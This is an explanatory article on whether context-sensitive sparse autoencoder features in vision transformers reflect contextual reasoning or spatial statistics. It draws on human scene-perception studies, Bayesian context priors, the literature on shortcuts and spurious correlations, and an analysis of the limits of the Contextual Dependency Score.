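# Context-sensitive features in vision transformers: contextual reasoning or spatial statistics?

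## What does it mean for a vision transformer feature to respond to context?

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and lets those vectors exchange information through an operation called attention. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that vision transformers can match or beat convolutional networks, the earlier standard, when trained on enough images. To find out what a network has learned, researchers often split its internal vectors into features, which are directions that each tend to become active for one kind of visual content, such as blue feathers or sand. Most features are active on patches that show that content, but some are active on patches that don't, because they respond to the rest of the image.

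Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a feature they label "Despair" in a CLIP model, which learns by matching images with captions. In one picture, the feature is most active on a patch of bare floor in the background. They traced this activation back through the network, scoring each input patch by its contribution, and the trace led to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. They also report that the feature fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, found what they call "Elsewhere" features in the model DINOv2. These fire across the image except on a particular object, but they stop firing when the object is removed.

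Researchers explain behaviour like this in three quite different ways.

On the scene-inference reading, the network combines the pills and the face into something like a judgement about the situation, and it would do the same for an arrangement that was not in its training data. He, Chen and colleagues (2021) lean towards this reading in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*. Their network fills in hidden parts of photographs, and they hypothesise that this "reasoning-like behavior" is linked to the learning of useful representations.

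On the more modest spatial-statistics reading, the network has learned where things usually appear in photographs and what usually appears together, and "Despair" records a frequent pairing. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes training on unlabelled images in terms that suit this reading, as "leveraging the natural co-occurrences of patterns in images", though it makes no claim about individual features.

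On the storage reading, the network needs somewhere to keep information about the whole image, and it uses patches with little detail of their own to lose, such as plain floor. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, link the most context-sensitive features to outlier tokens, a small number of patch vectors with unusually large norms that hold image-wide information. If they are right, the feature responds on the floor because the network stores information there, and its position has no meaning.

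The storage reading is compatible with either of the others. It explains where a feature fires, while scene inference and spatial statistics explain what the stored content is. The "Despair" case cannot show which of those two is right, since pills next to a frowning face could support a judgement about a scene or could equally be a common pairing in captioned pictures.

### From image to tokens

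A vision transformer divides an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into $N = HW/P^2$ square patches of side $P$. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and 16-pixel patches, this gives $224^2/16^2 = 196$ patches in a 14 by 14 grid. Each patch holds $16 \times 16 \times 3 = 768$ colour values, which a learned linear projection maps to a vector called the patch token. In the "Base" size of the model, this vector also has 768 entries. The network then adds a class token at the front, bringing the total to 197 tokens. The class token belongs to no patch and is used to gather information for an answer about the whole image.

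Each token also receives a position embedding, a signal that marks its place in the grid. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020) explains that without one, a transformer block takes no account of the order of the patches. The block could not distinguish a face from the same face with its patches shuffled. In the original design, the network learns the position embeddings from scratch. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, nearby patches had similar embeddings, and the embeddings reflected the rows and columns of the grid. DINOv3 instead gives each patch coordinates in a box and adjusts attention according to the relative position of two patches. In both designs, a feature can come to depend on position, and the network can learn, for example, that sky tends to be near the top edge.

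Attention is the step that mixes the patches. From each token the network computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Token $i$ then collects a weighted sum of all the values:

$$\text{out}_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{D_h})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{D_h})}$$

Here $D_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel (12 in the Base model). The exponential is never zero, so every token gives every other token some weight, and after one layer the token for the floor patch can carry information from any patch in the image. By contrast, each unit in the early layers of a convolutional network receives input only from a small neighbourhood.

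Trained networks use this freedom. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers attend to most of the image, while others attend only to nearby patches. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, averaged attention distances over 5,000 images and found the same mixture in the lowest layers, but in the highest layers every head was global. Local attention also has to be learned. When the larger models were trained only on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, their lower layers did not learn to attend locally.

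Skip connections help each token retain information about its own patch. They add the token's previous value back in after each attention step and again after the small network that processes each token separately. Raghu and colleagues found that these connections carry much of the information to later layers, and that patch tokens in the final block still resemble the image most strongly at their own location, though tokens at the edge also resemble other edge positions. A late patch token therefore mixes information from its own patch with information from elsewhere, in proportions that vary from token to token. This is why interpreting a feature by its location often works but can also mislead.

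### What the training rewards

A handful of model families recur in the experiments, and they differ mainly in their training objectives.

- CLIP, from Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, learned from 400 million image–text pairs: in a batch of $N$ images and $N$ texts, training raises the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ false ones.
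- SigLIP 2, from Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, treats each image–text combination as a separate yes-or-no decision, and adds captioning and, for the last fifth of training, objectives borrowed from the DINO line.
- DINOv2, from Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, uses neither text nor labels: a student network has to match the class token that a teacher network, a running average of past students, computes from a different crop of the same image, and it also has to match the teacher's patch tokens at places hidden from the student.
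- DINOv3 keeps both of these objectives and adds a term that holds the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier checkpoint.
- Masked autoencoders hide 75% of the patches and learn to reconstruct the missing pixels.
- Supervised models such as DeiT learn to predict human-assigned labels from the class token.

These objectives affect patch tokens differently. In DeiT, the loss is computed only from the class token, but only the patches vary between images, so attention has to pass information between the two. Nothing in that loss requires the token over the floor to keep describing floor. The same is true of CLIP, which compares one vector per image with one vector per text. Masked autoencoders and DINOv2 are instead scored on individual hidden patches, and they can do well only by using the visible ones, so they are explicitly trained to use context. Some context dependence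 should therefore appear in all of these models, and finding it is weak evidence for any particular interpretation.

Patch tokens can also lose their locality during long training. Siméoni and colleagues found that patch tokens grew steadily more similar to the class token over a long run. Image classification kept improving, but segmentation, which needs a prediction for each location, declined after roughly 200,000 steps. Patch norms stayed stable throughout, so the known kind of outlier token was not the cause. DINOv3 adds a loss term to counter this effect.

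### Sparse autoencoders and their labels

The 768 numbers in a token are hard to interpret one by one, because each takes part in representing many things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the token as a sum of a few directions from a much larger learned dictionary. In the version that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use, an encoder computes the activations $f(x)$ from a token $x$, and a decoder rebuilds the token from them:

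$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$, where the first term penalises reconstruction error and the second keeps most activations at zero. A feature is one column $d_k$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ together with its activation $f_k(x)$ on each token. Stevens and colleagues use 24,576 features for tokens of 768 entries. Others replace the penalty with a hard limit on the number of active features. Ro and colleagues keep about 30 active per token, and Fel and colleagues keep only 8 out of 32,000. For the smallest CLIP model that Ro and colleagues studied, the features leave about a tenth of the variance in the tokens unexplained.

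The autoencoder processes each token separately, so if a feature fires on the floor because of the pills, the transformer must have already moved information about the pills into the floor token.

To label a feature, researchers usually run many images through the model, collect the patches or images on which the feature fires most strongly, and look for what they have in common. This can help rule out a wrong label. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature that responds to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, then searched DINOv2 for a counterpart. The nearest candidate fired on the Brazilian pictures, but its strongest examples in ImageNet were lamps, so the researchers rejected the Brazil label.

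However, the procedure assumes that the patch where a feature fires shows what made it fire. That is a fair assumption for blue feathers, but it fails for "Despair", where the top patch shows a floor. A person looking at the top patches will either call the feature "floor" or find no theme, because the strongest patches of such features are scattered over the image, as Han and colleagues note. A person may also label an "Elsewhere" feature "background", which leaves out the object the feature depends on. Even a label that names the right object may not show how much of the image the feature uses. Ro and colleagues point out that a feature labelled "dog" might combine evidence from the whole animal or respond mainly to a texture such as fur.

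Han and colleagues went through the first 100 features in each layer of a CLIP model by hand and counted those whose strongest patches did not match the patches that caused the activation, the feature's effective receptive field. Below layer 9 they found very few, all of them active only on the class token. The share then rose to a peak of about 14% in layer 22 of 24, among features for rather abstract content such as "knight in armour" or "three". The rise with depth fits what attention does to the tokens, but the percentage is rough because it rests on about 14 features, sorted by a judgement the researchers themselves call subjective.

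### Linear probes and feature removal

Two further tools connect features to what a model can do. A linear probe is a linear predictor that researchers train on frozen tokens. If it can predict depth or object class from them, that information is present in a form that is easy to read. Whether the model itself relies on it is a separate matter. Fel and colleagues use a convenient identity to see which features a probe draws on. Since a token is roughly the sum of its active features, the probe's score for an output with weights $w$ is, up to a constant,

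$$w \cdot x \approx \sum_k f_k(x)\,(w \cdot d_k)$$

so each feature contributes its activation times its alignment with the probe. This is how they found that classifiers on DINOv2 make use of "Elsewhere" features, which nobody would find by looking only at patches that show the object.

Removing a feature tests what it contributes to the model's output. Stevens and colleagues encode a token, keep the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$, change the chosen feature's activation, decode, and add the error back. When they set feature $k$ to zero, the other terms cancel, leaving $x' = x - f_k(x)\,d_k$. In one test they suppressed a "blue feathers" feature in CLIP's tokens for a picture of a blue jay, and the predicted species changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In another they suppressed a "sand" feature in every DINOv2 token of a beach picture. A segmentation probe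 then labelled the sand as earth or water and mostly kept its labels for the other regions. These are hand-picked demonstrations on features with an obvious location. They show that the output depends on the feature, but not which part of the image activated it, which is the harder question for "Despair".

Researchers can also remove whole groups of features. Ro and colleagues subtract a chosen group's entire contribution to the tokens and then train a new probe on what is left, whereas Stevens and colleagues keep the trained probe fixed. If a fixed probe's accuracy drops, that probe depended on the removed features. A retrained probe can switch to other evidence, so its accuracy may hold up even when the fixed probe's accuracy drops. If the retrained probe's accuracy also drops, the remaining features could not make up the loss, at least for a linear predictor.

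## What separates contextual reasoning from spatial statistics?

Research on human vision suggests that the contrast between the scene-inference and spatial-statistics readings of a feature such as "Despair" is too simple. People are very good at using an object's surroundings to recognise it, and much of that skill consists of learned expectations about what appears where. Finding that a feature depends on such regularities therefore does not rule out contextual reasoning. It is more useful to ask which regularities the feature has captured and which changes to a picture would leave its response intact.

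### How people use context

Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, proposed that five relations tie an object to an ordinary scene. Objects rest on surfaces (support) and hide what is behind them (interposition). They appear in some scenes and not in others (probability), and they have typical places within those scenes (position) and familiar sizes relative to other objects (size). The researchers then drew scenes that violated these relations, such as a fire hydrant in a kitchen (probability) or on top of a mailbox in a street (position).

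In the main experiment, 96 students read the name of an object and then saw a scene for 150 milliseconds, too briefly for a second eye movement. A dot then marked where an object had been, and the students had to say whether that object was the one named. They missed 24.9% of the objects in normal settings and 45.0% of those that broke at least one rule. Their sensitivity, which measures detection separately from a tendency to say yes, fell from 1.62 with no violations to 0.54 with three.

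Objects that obeyed the rules were no harder to detect when something else in the scene broke them, so a sofa floating over the street did not make a hydrant on the pavement harder to detect. The students had evidently understood what kind of scene they were looking at, and their correct expectations either made the object that broke the rules harder to detect or did not help them detect it. Anyone who relies on learned regularities will do better on common cases but worse on rare ones like these.

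The two hydrants show that people use more than a list of the objects present. A sink, a stove and a frying pan make a hydrant unlikely anywhere in the picture. But a hydrant belongs on a street with a mailbox, so a viewer could not tell from the list that a hydrant on top of the mailbox is odd. The viewer has to register where the two objects are relative to each other. Yet the hydrant in the kitchen was no more disruptive than the one on the mailbox.

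Other experiments kept the objects the same and changed only their arrangement. Bar and Ullman (1996), in *Spatial context in recognition*, found that people recognised individual objects faster and with fewer errors when the objects were in their proper spatial relations. Oliva and Torralba, in *The role of context in object recognition*, describe an experiment by Green and Hummel in which people saw a pitcher for 50 milliseconds and then a glass. They identified the glass more accurately if the pitcher had faced toward it rather than away. The pair was the same in both cases, so how often pitchers and glasses appear together cannot explain the difference.

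Some psychologists call this body of knowledge scene grammar. Draschkow and Võ (2017), in *Scene grammar shapes the way we interact with objects*, distinguish semantic rules (a pot belongs in a kitchen) from syntactic ones (a pot needs a surface and usually rests on a stove). They describe these as rules that people learn and keep updating throughout their lives, so scene grammar need not be more principled than statistics, despite the comparison with language.

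The learning itself looks statistical, and so do the limits on how it transfers. Oliva and Torralba review experiments on contextual cueing, in which people search for a target such as a letter T among Ls. When the same arrangement of distractors keeps predicting the same target location, people learn to use it, whether or not they are aware of it. What they learn carries over to a stretched version of the display, but much less well to a new viewpoint. In one study it did not carry over when the letters around the target moved together to another part of the display.

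Researchers disagree about whether context changes what people see or only how they answer. Hollingworth and Henderson suggested that it changes only their answers, since someone who recognises a street can guess that it contains a mailbox. The fall in sensitivity that Biederman and colleagues measured is evidence against guessing as the whole explanation, but it hasn't settled the dispute. The dispute is about the stage at which an expectation takes effect, but on both accounts the expectation comes from experience of which things usually appear together.

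### Context as a prior

Torralba and Sinha (2001), in *Contextual Priming for Object Detection*, put this idea into a formula. They divide the measurements from an image into local ones, $v_L$, taken where the object might be, and contextual ones, $v_C$, taken from everything around it. Let $O$ describe the object by its category, location and size. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(O \mid v_L, v_C) = \frac{P(v_L \mid O, v_C)}{P(v_L \mid v_C)}\,P(O \mid v_C)$$

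For competing explanations of the same patch, the denominator is constant and drops out. The usual next step is an independence assumption, $P(v_L \mid O, v_C) \approx P(v_L \mid O)$. In words, once the object is known, the surroundings carry no further information about how the object itself looks. This leaves the contextual-prior formula:

$$P(\text{object} \mid \text{local}, \text{context}) \propto P(\text{local} \mid \text{object}) \times P(\text{object} \mid \text{context})$$

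Suppose that a blurred picture shows something with a handle and a barrel, which could be a hairdryer or a drill. A hairdryer would produce this blur with probability 0.4 and a drill with probability 0.6, so the local evidence slightly favours the drill. In a bathroom, the prior might be 0.9 for a hairdryer and 0.1 for a drill. The probability of a hairdryer is then

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.9}{0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.36}{0.42} \approx 0.86$$

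In a workshop with the priors reversed, it is

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.1}{0.4 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.04}{0.58} \approx 0.07$$

The same blur gets opposite names in the two rooms, and both answers are the best available on this evidence.

If the picture is sharper and the local evidence favours the drill by 0.99 to 0.01, that evidence outweighs the bathroom prior, and the probability of a drill is about 0.92. People do much the same. Torralba and Sinha show a blurred street scene in which viewers see a car and a pedestrian, although the "pedestrian" is the same car shape rotated by 90 degrees. Without the blur, viewers see a rotated car. A system that recognises a clearly visible object in the wrong scene may therefore only be weighing a prior against strong local evidence.

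In *Contextual Modulation of Target Saliency*, Torralba calls the independence assumption "a convenient approximation" that suits cases where the description $O$ fully determines what the object looks like. If $O$ leaves out lighting or pose, the surroundings still carry information about the object's appearance, as Torralba and Sinha acknowledge. The formula also fits a vision transformer only loosely, because it keeps local and contextual evidence separate until the end, whereas attention mixes them inside the patch token from the first layer. The formula describes what good use of context would achieve, and a network could reach a similar result by other means.

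Crude information about context can help predict which objects a picture contains and roughly where they are. Torralba's program summarised each whole picture in 60 numbers, without identifying any object in it. Using only these numbers, it predicted whether people, furniture, vehicles or trees were present, and was right for 81% of the test scenes. When used to locate heads, it selected a region that covered a third of the picture on average and contained 87% of the heads. No part of the program interprets what is happening in the scene. A feature can therefore depend heavily on the whole image, and be more useful for it, while capturing no more than a scene's general layout.

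### Four kinds of context use

If good use of context is statistical, "statistics or reasoning" is a poor way to divide the evidence. A better way is to sort it into four kinds of context use, ordered by how much change each can withstand.

| Kind of context use | What it draws on | Example | Change that should defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position statistics | Where things appear in the frame | A red blob low in the picture is more likely to be a hydrant | Shifting the crop or tilting the camera |
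| Co-occurrence statistics | Which objects and scenes appear together | A red blob in a street is more likely to be a hydrant | Moving the hydrant to a kitchen |
| Object relations | How particular objects stand to one another | A red blob on the pavement is more likely to be a hydrant than one on a mailbox | Pairing objects whose relation the system has never learned |
| Adaptive inference | Relations that still hold when a familiar pairing is broken | A "hydrant" in a kitchen that is shorter than the cup beside it is probably a toy | Breaking the general rules too, such as those about size and support |

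Spatial statistics consist of position and co-occurrence statistics. Contextual reasoning begins with object relations, because a hydrant can stand on a pavement anywhere in the frame, and its clearest case is adaptive inference. What Biederman and colleagues call "position" belongs with object relations, since it concerns where a hydrant is relative to the mailbox and the pavement, regardless of where it is in the picture. Their results also show that the ladder is not a sequence of processing steps. If people listed the objects before working out their arrangement, the hydrant in the kitchen should have disrupted them more than the one on the mailbox.

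Extending the bathroom example shows what adaptive inference requires. Suppose the object is as blurred as before, but its tip touches the tiles and a small heap of dust lies on the floor directly below. The room still favours a hairdryer, but the dust and the contact with the wall favour a drill. Someone who has never seen a drill in a bathroom can work that out from what drills do elsewhere. A sharper view of the object cannot explain the right answer, because the object is no clearer than it was.

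These kinds of context use are hard to tell apart in ordinary photographs, as Greene (2013) found in *Statistics of high-level scene context* by measuring the regularities directly. Four people labelled 48,167 objects in 3,499 pictures of 16 kinds of scene, from bathrooms to coasts. A linear classifier given only the list of objects in each picture identified the kind of scene 92% of the time. Accuracy was slightly lower, at 89.6%, when the classifier was also given the quarter of the picture in which each object lay. Most objects appeared in only one or two kinds of scene, so their locations added little information, and the extra inputs gave the classifier more to learn from the same number of examples.

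This is not good evidence that relations are uninformative, because knowing which quarter of a picture a telephone is in isn't enough to tell whether it is on the table. In Greene's example, dining rooms and conference rooms both have tables and chairs and may both have a telephone, but a telephone on top of the table points to a conference room. Still, a list of objects is enough to identify most scenes, so a network trained to name scenes in ordinary photographs would gain little from also learning relations. Training a network to predict the contents of hidden patches may reward learning relations more.

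Greene also separates regularities of the world from regularities of photographs. Doors appear higher in the frame in indoor pictures than in outdoor ones, although in both places they start at the ground. Photographers tend to centre the objects that best identify a scene. Position statistics are at the bottom of the ladder because they partly reflect these habits, and a different photographer is enough to change them.

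Co-occurrence statistics describe both human and machine judgements. In *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) gave two vision-language models images of a single object on a grey background and asked which of eight scenes it came from. The models were right 58.6% and 53.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Counting any scene in which the object occurs as correct raised the figures to about 85%. Both models did better with objects that are common in their scene and rare elsewhere, and these properties also predict how well people do. With no background to use, the models must have relied on learned associations, and people could hardly do the task any other way.

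### Is reasoning only richer statistics?

There is a serious argument that every kind of context use in the table is statistical, because each amounts to a conditional probability. Position statistics condition on a place in the frame, co-occurrence statistics on the scene, and object relations on a neighbouring object and its relative location. Adaptive inference conditions on more factors, including sizes, surfaces and what things are for, but it doesn't add a different kind of ingredient. Even relations can emerge from very crude processing. When Oliva and Torralba averaged hundreds of photographs with a keyboard at the centre, a faint monitor and table appeared around it. Human performance also fits the argument, since people miss misplaced objects and transfer learned arrangements poorly. If human vision is the model for contextual reasoning, then contextual reasoning consists of learned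 regularities.

Those who think the difference is real can grant all of this and point to what happens outside the training data. As Bell and Wang (2024) note in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly but can give different outputs on any other input. The 617 kinds of object in Greene's collection form about 190,000 possible pairs, only 9% of which ever appeared together. A system that relies on the frequency of pairs has no direct evidence about the other 173,000 or so, whereas one that represents "resting on" separately from the objects involved can deal with a hydrant on a fridge the first time it sees one. Hafri and Firestone argue in *The Perception of Relations* that human vision has something like this ability, automatically sorting arrangements of objects into types of relation much as it registers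 colour and shape.

Similar scores also need not come from similar use of context. Greene compared the object-list classifier with people who had seen scenes only briefly. Both had an overall sensitivity of 0.85 on the measure used, but across the broad classes of indoor, urban and natural scenes, the classifier's pattern of errors was almost opposite to the human one, with a correlation of −0.88. That correlation is based on only three classes, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but the mismatch is still evidence that the classifier and people used context differently.

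Spatial statistics could also explain some generalization to new pairs, because neural networks represent similar objects in similar ways rather than storing a table of pairs. Experience with cups on tables may therefore carry over to mugs on desks, and perhaps to hydrants on fridges. This narrows the gap between spatial statistics and contextual reasoning, but how far and in which direction the experience carries over depends on what the network has learned. Whether to call this "reasoning" is a matter of taste. Researchers can use pictures that break one regularity at a time to determine whether a feature that detects "cup on table" still responds when the cup is under the table.

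### What makes a regularity a shortcut?

To describe suspect uses of context, machine-learning researchers call a correlation spurious if a model shouldn't rely on it, and call a decision rule that does rely on it a shortcut. Whether a model should rely on a correlation depends on what the model is for, so these terms don't provide a quick way to separate mere statistics from understanding.

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and bright nights. The phase of the moon drives both, so the correlation is spurious, but the brightness of the night would still predict the tide fairly well. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) formally defines a spurious correlation in machine learning as an association between a label and an attribute that is "non-predictive" of the label. In the training data, however, the attribute does help to predict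 the label, which is why models learn it. "Non-predictive" must therefore refer to some wider set of cases, which the definition does not specify.

Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers to see what researchers mean in practice. Only 12 relied on causation. In 44% of the papers, researchers objected that the correlation fails on new data, in 36% that it is irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it could cause harm, and in 18% that a human would not use it. Many papers included more than one of these objections.

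Each reason is harder to defend when the correlation involves context. For example, computer-vision researchers commonly treat the background as irrelevant, as in the well-known case of a classifier that mistakes a cow for a camel because the cow is standing on sand. Bell and Wang respond with an ImageNet picture labeled "tench", a kind of fish, that shows a person posing with a catch. The person is irrelevant only because the task allows a single label and that label names the fish, but the person is essential to understanding what is happening in the picture.

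The appeal to human vision is no stronger, because people also rely on context. Bell and Wang quote Geirhos and colleagues (2020), who wrote an influential account of shortcuts, as objecting that a rule based on texture alone misses object recognition "as it is understood for human vision". That objection is reasonable for texture, but it doesn't extend to context, which the students were using when they missed a hydrant nearly twice as often if it was in the wrong place.

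Failure on new data is the most useful of these criteria. In that sense, a "spurious correlation" here means a link between a cue and a label that holds in the training data but fails where the model is used. Bell and Wang point out that researchers rarely specify which new data they mean, and that no correlation could hold in all possible data. The criterion is therefore definite only once someone specifies where the model will be used.

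Bell and Wang give an example from work by Zech and colleagues, in which a model for detecting pneumonia had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place at the corner of a chest X-ray. Hospitals put the token in slightly different places and have different rates of pneumonia, so the token helped to predict the disease at the hospitals in the training data. It would not help at a new hospital, and it is no use at any hospital to a doctor who wants to know about a patient's lungs. But the token's position would be the right cue for sorting old X-rays by hospital.

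## How is a feature's dependence on context measured?

Researchers can test whether a feature depends on context by changing what surrounds a patch while keeping the patch the same. Ro and colleagues do this by cropping the same image twice, one patch apart, and measuring how far the feature's activation moves. Han and colleagues leave the image unchanged and trace an activation back to the patches that contributed to it. The two methods can give different results because an activation can depend on distant parts of an image and still stay in one place.

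### The Contextual Dependency Score

Ro and colleagues assign every feature a Contextual Dependency Score (CDS). They calculate it as follows for CLIP-B/16, the smallest CLIP model they studied.

1. They find the five pictures in ImageNet's validation set on which the feature fires most strongly.
2. They resize each picture to 240 by 240 pixels, one patch wider and taller than the model's input. From this they cut two crops of 224 by 224 pixels, one from the upper left and one from the lower right.
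3. They run both crops through the model and the autoencoder, and record the feature's activation on every patch that the crops share. These patches form a 13 by 13 grid, and each has exactly the same pixels in both crops.
4. They divide each of the two activation maps by its total, so that it sums to 1, and compare the maps using the earth mover's distance. They average the result over the five pictures and divide by the diagonal of the shared grid.

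The earth mover's distance treats each map as a heap of earth spread over the grid. It is the least work that turns one heap into the other, where work means the amount of earth times the distance it travels. If $T_{ab}$ is the amount that goes from patch $a$ to patch $b$, then

$$\text{EMD}(P, Q) = \min_{T \geq 0} \sum_{a,b} T_{ab}\,\lVert a - b \rVert$$

where the amounts leaving each patch must add up to its value in $P$, and the amounts arriving must add up to its value in $Q$. Distances are in patches. For a model with $p$ patches along each side and a shift of $s$ patches, the score of feature $j$ over $k$ pictures is

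$$\text{CDS}_j = \frac{1}{k\,(p-s)\sqrt{2}} \sum_{m=1}^{k} \text{EMD}\big(\mathcal{N}(M_{j,1}^{(m)}),\, \mathcal{N}(M_{j,2}^{(m)})\big)$$

Here $M_{j,1}^{(m)}$ and $M_{j,2}^{(m)}$ are the activation maps from the two crops of picture $m$, and $\mathcal{N}$ divides a map by the sum of its values. Dividing by the diagonal makes scores comparable between models with finer and coarser grids.

In CLIP-B/16, $p$ is 14 and $s$ is 1, so the diagonal is $13\sqrt{2} \approx 18.38$ patches. Suppose a feature fires on a single patch in each crop, and this spike moves 6 patches across and 8 down between the crops. The distance is $\sqrt{6^2 + 8^2} = 10$ patches, and the score for that picture is $10/18.38 \approx 0.54$. If only half of the activation moves, the score is 0.27. A spike that stays on the same piece of the picture scores 0. The maximum score is about 0.92, which occurs when a spike moves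 from one corner of the shared grid to the opposite one.

Ro and colleagues show two features with very different scores, both from a CLIP model with a 23 by 23 shared grid. One scores 0.017, which means its activation moves by about half a patch on average. It fires on a specific object or visual attribute, and its top images share a clear theme. The other scores 0.32, which means its activation moves by more than ten patches. Its activation is diffuse, and its top images have less in common, although other high-scoring features do have a recognisable theme.

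### How many features score highly

When Ro and colleagues plotted the scores of all features in a model, most fell into one large peak near zero, with smaller peaks at higher scores. They placed a threshold by eye between the large peak and the smaller ones, and called the features above it high-CDS features.

| Model | Shared grid | Threshold | Threshold in patches | High-CDS features | Share |
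|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 13 × 13 | 0.14 | 2.6 | 7,247 of 24,576 | 29% |
| CLIP-L/14 | 15 × 15 | 0.20 | 4.2 | 4,881 of 32,768 | 15% |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | 23 × 23 | 0.13 | 4.2 | 10,445 of 32,768 | 32% |

The same general shape appeared in DINOv2, SigLIP 2 and the supervised model DeiT3, so it isn't specific to CLIP. The percentages are less reliable. CLIP-L/14-336px is a version of CLIP-L/14 for larger images, but has twice the share of high-CDS features. Part of that difference may come from the threshold, because a feature with a score of 0.15 counts as high in one model and low in the other. The percentages support the claim that a substantial minority of features have unstable locations, but not a ranking of models by how much context they use.

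### What the score leaves out

Context dependence is the degree to which a feature's activation at a patch changes when the rest of the image changes. The CDS captures only changes in how the activation is distributed across patches, because step 4 divides each map by its own total. If a feature fires on a single patch, the same one in both crops, but at a strength of 50 in one and 5 in the other, the change in surroundings has evidently reduced its activation by 90%. Both maps nevertheless become a single 1 at the same place, so the score is 0. If the feature doesn't fire at all in one crop, that map's total is zero and the score is undefined.

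One could detect this more simply by adding up the absolute differences between the raw maps and dividing by the sum of both, which gives $45/55 \approx 0.82$ for the weakened spike. But this measure would give any jump a score of 1, whether the spike moved by one patch or by ten. The earth mover's distance distinguishes small moves from large ones, so a full account of context dependence would need both kinds of measurement.

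A feature that depends on distant parts of the image may also get a low CDS if its location is stable. The "Elsewhere" features in DINOv2 depend on an object on which they don't fire. A shift of one patch normally leaves the object in the picture, so their activation maps should hardly move and their scores should be close to 0, even though the object may be far from where they fire. Ro and colleagues describe the CDS as a measure of "information scope", the area that a feature's evidence comes from, but it measures that area only if features with a wide scope also tend to change where they fire.

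Position causes a different problem. Imagine a feature that fires at row 7, column 7 of the model's grid, whatever the picture shows there. When the crop shifts, a different piece of the picture arrives at that spot, so on the shared grid the activation moves by one diagonal step, or $\sqrt{2}$ patches. The score is

$$\frac{s\sqrt{2}}{(p-s)\sqrt{2}} = \frac{s}{p-s} = \frac{1}{13} \approx 0.08$$

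This is well below the threshold of 0.14. In the two larger models the same feature would score 0.07 and 0.04, also below the threshold. A feature that depends only on height in the frame, and fires evenly along one row, would move by a single patch and score about 0.05 in CLIP-B/16. Purely positional features therefore count as local and do not appear among the high-CDS features, even though their activation does not depend on what the patch contains.

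Larger shifts would make positional features easier to identify. In CLIP-B/16, a positional feature's score would rise to $2/12 \approx 0.17$ for a shift of two patches and $3/11 \approx 0.27$ for three, while the score of a feature that follows its content would stay near 0. Ro and colleagues varied the shift from one to six patches, but only to study the model's attention to outlier tokens.

High scores are ambiguous too, because the shift makes two changes and either could cause an activation to jump. Every shared patch moves one row and one column in the grid, so it receives a new position embedding. The shift also replaces 27 of the 196 patches, because one row and one column leave the picture at one pair of edges and another row and column enter at the opposite pair.

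A kitchen remains the same kitchen when its edges move by only 16 pixels, so a feature that represents "kitchen" generally should not move far across the image. Its strength might well stay the same even if its location changes. A high score therefore shows that the feature's location is unstable, not that its meaning depends on fine details of the scene. This is partly why Ro and colleagues connect high-CDS features with outlier tokens, whose locations are unstable in the same way.

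Five pictures is also a small sample. Suppose that a CLIP-B/16 feature makes the ten-patch jump in 30% of pictures and doesn't move in the rest. Its true average is $0.3 \times 0.54 \approx 0.16$, just above the threshold. In a sample of five, one jump gives an average of 0.11, below the threshold, so the feature needs at least two jumps to count as high. The chance of getting fewer is $0.7^5 + 5 \times 0.3 \times 0.7^4 \approx 0.53$, so the feature would get the wrong label more often than not. This calculation assumes that the five pictures are a random sample, but they are the ones with the strongest activations, so the score may be a poor guide to how a feature behaves when it activates weakly.

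Finally, a score describes a feature in one trained dictionary, and another dictionary for the same model may contain no equivalent. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained several autoencoders on the same tokens from different random starting points and paired the features whose directions agreed best. Li then removed a feature from the model, separately removed its partner, and compared the effects on the output. Li counted a pair as equivalent if the squared difference between the effects was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first feature's effect. Between 12% and 70% of pairs met this standard, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the dictionary. No pairs met it in two controls, one using random directions and the other using shuffled partners.

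Features with the same direction can fail because they fire on different patches. Comparing what the two features add to the tokens, Li writes the error as

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths, $c$ the agreement of their directions and $\rho$ the agreement of their activations from token to token. With equal strengths and identical directions ($r = c = 1$), an activation agreement of 0.8 still gives an error of 0.4, above the limit of 0.25. The CDS depends entirely on where a feature fires, so partners of this kind could easily receive different scores. Li did not compute the CDS, and trained the autoencoders on only 4,000 images, so it remains open how much the share of high-CDS features would change from one dictionary to the next.

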